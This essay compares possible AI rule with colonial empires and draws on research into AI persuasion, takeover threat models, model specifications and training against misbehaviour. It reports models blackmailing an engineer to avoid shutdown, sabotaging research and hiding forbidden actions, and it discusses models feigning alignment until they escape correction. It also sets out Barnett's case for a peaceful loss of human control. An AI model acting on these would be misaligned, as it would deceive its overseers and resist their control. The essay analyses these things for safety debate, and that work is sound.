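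Chatbots can change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments with British adults in which a political conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 percent. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

AI models can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to people in Britain for about seven minutes about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the larger of the paper's two studies, these conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The arguments that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had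 not supported the cause, whereas most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. A government could probably use such conversations to mobilize its supporters more easily than to make its opponents obey. The opposition could use them too, if it had access to AI that the government did not control.

All these participants had agreed to have a conversation for pay. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 American voters, and for eight weeks had it quietly argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to raise the subject only when this seemed natural. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third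 of these users, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Even then, it never came up for 40 percent of them.

The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which would change about 1 percent of votes in a referendum. Users who had an ordinary chatbot until the end of the experiment then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percent of votes. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people to discuss politics.

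A government could force people to have such conversations, for example by making them part of school or a condition of receiving benefits, so the experiment is more reassuring about companies in a democracy than about a dictator. But people would know the government was trying to persuade them, and some would resist. Colonial schools taught loyalty to the ruling country but also produced many of the nationalists. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans hold firm views on it. Persuading people that they should have no say in their government would probably be harder.

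People may be especially reluctant to accept rule by AI systems themselves. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of opinion research, describes a German experiment from 2020 in which participants consistently regarded public administration decisions made entirely by AI as illegitimate. They were more accepting when AI only assisted human officials. The experiment took place before most people had used a chatbot, so attitudes may have changed.

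Other methods might work better than argument. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a tool that uses an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences of a policy issue, then displays those experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. Among 181 participants, using the display made decisions seem more legitimate, even though every decision went against the participant's own preference. Fulay wants to help democracies keep the trust of people who lose a vote, but a dictator could copy the display and fill it with invented experiences.

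A dictator might be able to silence opponents without changing what they believed. AI systems could fill public discussion with invented supporters of the government, so that each opponent felt alone and kept quiet, as in Kuran's model. People would still consider the government illegitimate, but they would have trouble finding out that others agreed.

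## Would AI systems in power care whether their rule is rightful?

A dictator who ruled through AI would have grown up among people and probably share some of their ideas about right and wrong. An AI system that held power itself might share none of them. Once machines did the work its rule depended on, it would have no officers or lenders who could desert it. Legitimacy could then restrain it only through its own convictions, and few colonial rulers gave up territory out of conviction alone.

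### When AI power disempowers people

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) defines an AI takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. Bales thinks many writers are too quick to infer disempowerment from a seizure of power, because "power" can mean two things. Power over people is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power to act is the ability to achieve things, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can do more too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, energy and computers help with almost any goal. This argument is about power to act, so it does not directly imply that people would lose power.

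Bales distinguishes three ways in which they might:

- **Domination:** AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form friendships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

Colonial subjects did not always suffer all three. A farmer who rarely saw the district officer might run his own household much as before, yet have no say in his country's future. But the villagers whom the Congo's rulers forced to collect rubber lost nearly everything.

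An AI system might want power over people to use their labor or to stop them from interfering. A weak system could not gain that power, and a very strong one might not need it, because people would have nothing to offer and no way to threaten it. Bales calls the range between them a "Goldilocks zone" and is unsure whether it exists. Even within that range, trade might take fewer resources and carry less risk than force. The danger is greater if a system's goals have no limit in scale or time, because it might then take the land and energy people live on without wanting to govern anyone. That would be closer to the behavior of settlers who wanted land more than labor than to that of a colonial administration. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AI systems are far more capable than people and have such unlimited goals, but he finds the existing arguments for those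 assumptions speculative.

### Why a moral appeal might fail

When Montagu accused General Dyer of "frightfulness", he relied on his listeners being ashamed of behaving like Prussians. An AI system might feel no such shame. Bales assumes, for the sake of argument, that powerful AI systems' goals would not include respect for human flourishing, since nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they would. Such a system could understand all the arguments against its rule, and perhaps state them better than its critics, yet have no reason to act on them.

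Bales mentions a more hopeful possibility, from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, that any system clever enough to seize power could also reflect on its reasons for acting and would come to care about people as a result. The history of empire offers little support for this. Robert Cecil understood the Japanese case for racial equality well enough to argue against it at length. Clever men governed India for generations without concluding that they should leave, even though their consciences troubled them, and an AI system might not have a conscience at all.

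A system might also profess concern for people because doing so was useful. Developers retrain or withdraw models that behave badly, so a model with other goals would have reason to behave well until nobody could correct it. This would reverse the situation Kuran described, in which subjects hid their opinions from their ruler. Carlsmith (2025) therefore asks, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, for motives that would prevent a system from going rogue even when it had a real chance of succeeding. Such motives are hard to test for, because nobody can safely give a system the means to take over. Good behavior under supervision is a bit like the declarations of loyalty that colonial agents collected from chiefs, who had reasons to sign them regardless of what they believed.

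Researchers can sometimes catch a pretense by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic found its model Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now puts more effort into directly examining what happens inside models.

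There is a reasonable case that AI systems would care. AI models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including much of what people have written about tyranny, consent and rights. Developers then train them further on explicit principles. This might give a model something like a conscience, or at least commitments that people could hold it to. But the same writing includes Lorimer's division of humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage zones, and Sarraut's lectures to colonial officials. Exposure to moral argument does not determine which side a reader takes, so much depends on the later training.

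### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, and why, in a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, it warns that AI could let people seize power illegitimately without the human help they have always needed. It asks Claude to refuse to help with such a seizure, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone gained it by a process widely seen as fair, whether others can still check or undo it, and whether its holder acts openly. Colonial rule would have failed at least the second test, because its subjects had no lawful way to remove their rulers.

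A refusal by Claude could be more effective than one by a human official. When Paul Teitgen resigned over torture in Algiers, the French state carried on without him. If thousands of copies of one model did a government's work and all had the same scruple, they would all refuse at once. This uniformity is dangerous if the training has failed, because every copy would have the same fault.

Most of this concerns people who might misuse AI, but Anthropic also addresses power held by AI systems themselves. It asks Claude not to undermine human oversight during the current period of AI development, and to put this ahead of Claude's broader ethical judgment. It urges extreme caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not later take back.

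OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

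*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the changes, including a new section that tells models to support attempts to oversee them, correct them or shut them down, and to report any evidence that oversight has broken down. It also warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" is "risking paternalism or worse". Mowshowitz welcomes this section but regrets that OpenAI deleted a passage asking models to love humanity, which the company had treated as a matter of style. He thinks OpenAI relies on rules of action, whereas Anthropic puts more weight on character.

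This difference might matter for an AI system in power. A rule to obey human overseers could become meaningless if the overseers lost control, because nobody would be left to give orders. A system that cared about people would still have a reason to restore their control, but it would also have a motive to decide that it knew best. Neither approach is obviously safer, and both companies combine the two.

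These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026).

### Does the training carry over?

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behavior out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in scenarios that gave it the opportunity.

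| Additional training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Almost three times as much of this material | about 1% |
| A far smaller set of conversations advising people on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the model had to apply what it learned to a very different situation. In those conversations, a user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had revised each answer to bring it closer to the constitution, and when Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate was 19 percent. In another experiment, they reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent by training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave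 well. In further tests, the benefit of the documents lasted through later training.

One of their transcripts uses a scenario in which an AI assigned to serve American interests learns that an executive named Kyle is about to erase it and that he is having an affair. A model without the training on advice reasoned that the stakes justified blackmail. After that training, the model considered blackmail but rejected it, writing, "I'm being decommissioned through a legitimate company process." It accepted that the new managers had the right to make a decision it disagreed with. At least in its written reasoning, a model can treat an authority's legitimacy as a reason to defer to it.

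It is less clear how far this goes. Anthropic had trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on scenarios resembling the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude. They suspect that the model then falls back on what it learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the original tests, but the researchers say they cannot rule out that it would choose catastrophic action in some situations.

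Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical training in good behavior. The models could still end up with different values, which suggests that developers can influence a model's values through the principles they write.

Lindsey is less hopeful than the blackmail results might suggest. He writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the right aims, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Evan Hubinger (evhub), who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025)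 that most models at the time were "pretty well aligned". He would probably have trusted Claude 3 Opus's values after full reflection over an average person's, though he found it a close call. He was still very worried about later models.

None of these experiments involves a system that governs anyone. In the blackmail scenario, the company can erase the model, and the model has one crude means of resisting. The experiments show that training can give a model principles it applies outside the situations it was trained on, but they are much weaker evidence that a system with real power would give up that power when people asked.

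### Holding an AI system to its own principles

Colonized people often made progress by holding their rulers to principles the rulers professed. Egyptians quoted Wilson, and African campaigners quoted the Atlantic Charter. Rulers who professed popular sovereignty were vulnerable to this because, as Strang argues, it is incompatible with empire. An AI system that had absorbed Anthropic's or OpenAI's principles would have professed many that people could quote back to it, beginning with support for human oversight.

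A company wrote those principles, which some critics consider a defect. *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, a blog post, cites the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's argument that principles written by a private company lack democratic legitimacy, and adds that thoughtful authors are not necessarily accountable. This is a fair objection to letting companies decide how AI should behave. But people can use a principle they had no part in writing. Two politicians drafted the Atlantic Charter without consulting any Africans, and the Pan-African Congress in Manchester still invoked it in 1945 to demand self-government.

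The ruler has to hold the principle, though. Crawford's identity arguments work only on an audience that accepts the identity. Kutasov and colleagues found signs that their models do not fully identify as Claude. The models' answers matched the constitution better when they were asked what "Claude" thinks than when they were asked what they themselves think. The gap remained even in Opus 4.5. A model that regards Claude as a character it has learned about could agree that Claude would step down but not step down itself.

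How the system came to power would also matter. If it had seized power by force or deceit, it would already have broken its promise to accept correction, and reminding it of the promise would probably achieve little. A reminder would be more likely to work on a system that people had put in charge of more and more decisions, perhaps without meaning to give up control. That system might never have decided to rule, and could still regard human oversight as something it was supposed to protect.

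Even a sincere ruler can interpret a principle narrowly, as Churchill did with the Atlantic Charter. An AI system might decide that "human agency" meant only letting people choose their jobs and holidays. People would then need someone with influence over the system to share their reading, and other AI systems might fill that role. Bales notes that if some systems respected human flourishing and others did not, those that did might build institutions that limited what any system could do to people. A ruling system would then face the judgment of its peers, as colonial powers did at the United Nations, though people would have to hope that enough of those peers took their side.

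People could also appeal to self-determination. Humanity as a whole has never needed to claim it, because until now there was nobody to claim it against. But former colonies argued at the United Nations that people need self-determination to secure their other rights, and this argument extends fairly easily to AI rule, since an AI ruler could withdraw even generous terms.

### Rule for humanity's own good

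An AI system might defend its rule as the empires did, by claiming to govern for the benefit of the governed. The empires' claim was weak because their subjects were by nature as capable as their rulers. An AI system could have a much better case, because it might be more capable than any human government at preventing wars or curing diseases, and have the results to prove it.

People could not refute this by claiming to be just as capable. A better argument is the one the Manchester congress and the General Assembly later adopted, that a people's right to govern itself does not depend on how well it would do so. On that view, an AI system's superior ability would be a good reason to ask its advice but not a reason to obey it. Some people will find this hard to accept if self-government would lead to many avoidable deaths. Anticolonial leaders faced a milder version of that choice, and many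 believed they had the right to make it.

Colonial trusteeship implied that the guardian would leave one day. An AI guardian whose abilities kept growing would have no reason to expect its wards to catch up. Its claim to rule would be closer to Renan's permanent division between masters and workers than to the League of Nations' view that some peoples were not yet ready to govern themselves, even if the AI was far kinder.

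Bales compares legitimate power over others to an honorable basketball coach's power to decide how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to help them. Bales thinks power exercised for the ruler's own purposes is domination even when the subjects happen to benefit, although the benefit may count in its favor. The players can also leave the team. People who had agreed to AI rule would likewise need a way to withdraw their agreement, even when the system thought they were making a mistake.

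People's consent might also be poor evidence that a system's rule is rightful, because the system could have shaped what they wanted. OpenAI has tried to rule out one version of this problem. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says a model should help people reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as a decision that person has already made. Colonial officials often did something similar when they claimed to speak for peasants who had stayed silent, against nationalists who had spoken out.

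OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, presents benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own initiative. A model that followed this would have no mission to rule for anyone's good. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would address the problem earlier, by keeping AI systems from becoming so much more capable than people that they could plausibly claim to be their guardians. They would also require OpenAI and its competitors to hold back systems that could be profitable.

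### Barnett's defense of losing control peacefully

Some people question whether human control is worth keeping whatever the consequences. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made this case in January 2025 in the discussion beneath Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He compared humanity to the European aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution. Individual aristocrats often lived as well as before, and most other people became better off. He argued that AI systems with their own goals could likewise trade with humans to the benefit of both, and that these systems might have interests that matter morally. In his view, people should accept that AI systems will pursue their own aims, as parents accept this of their children, as long as the change is peaceful and lawful.

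Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what people would have left to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett replied that people would still own land, businesses and investments and could live on the income, as retirees do. Turner answered that if AI systems earned higher returns than people did, the AI systems would eventually own nearly everything.

Simple arithmetic shows how both could be right. Suppose people begin with 90 percent of all wealth and earn 5 percent a year, while AI systems earn 10 percent, and everyone reinvests everything. After fifty years people own about 47 percent, and after a century about 8 percent, although they are more than 130 times richer than at the start. If people instead spent their income, as retirees do, their wealth would stay the same, and after a century they would own less than 0.1 percent of the total. They could still live comfortably,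 unless the AI systems bid up the price of necessities such as land and energy.

All of this assumes that the law will continue to protect human property. Turner doubted that it would bind superintelligent systems, and asked whether chimpanzees could have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitat. Barnett pointed out that every individual is already at the mercy of the rest of society, and that the law protects most of them well enough. AI systems might also want secure property among themselves and find it risky to make exceptions, but a legal system can reliably protect those who run it while giving no protection to those it leaves out. Settlers' law in Australia secured property among the settlers, yet for two centuries it treated the land they had taken as having belonged to nobody.

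The comparison with the aristocracy also leaves out the kind of power people would lose. Aristocrats gave up power over others but still had at least as much say in government as anyone else. Britain likewise had less influence in the world after its empire ended but still governed itself. If AI systems outgrew humanity but left people governing themselves, Barnett would have a strong case. Bales imagines something like this, with AI systems building a civilization across the galaxy while people keep the Earth. But people who could no longer decide what happened on Earth would be in the position of Britain's colonies, and having reached that position lawfully would not help them much.

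Barnett's point about the moral standing of AI systems is harder to answer. If AI systems had interests of their own and vastly outnumbered people, it would be awkward for humans to claim self-determination and deny it to them. Bales allows that a society in which AI systems had most of the influence might be just once it existed, but adds that this does not make it desirable while people are still deciding whether to create such systems.
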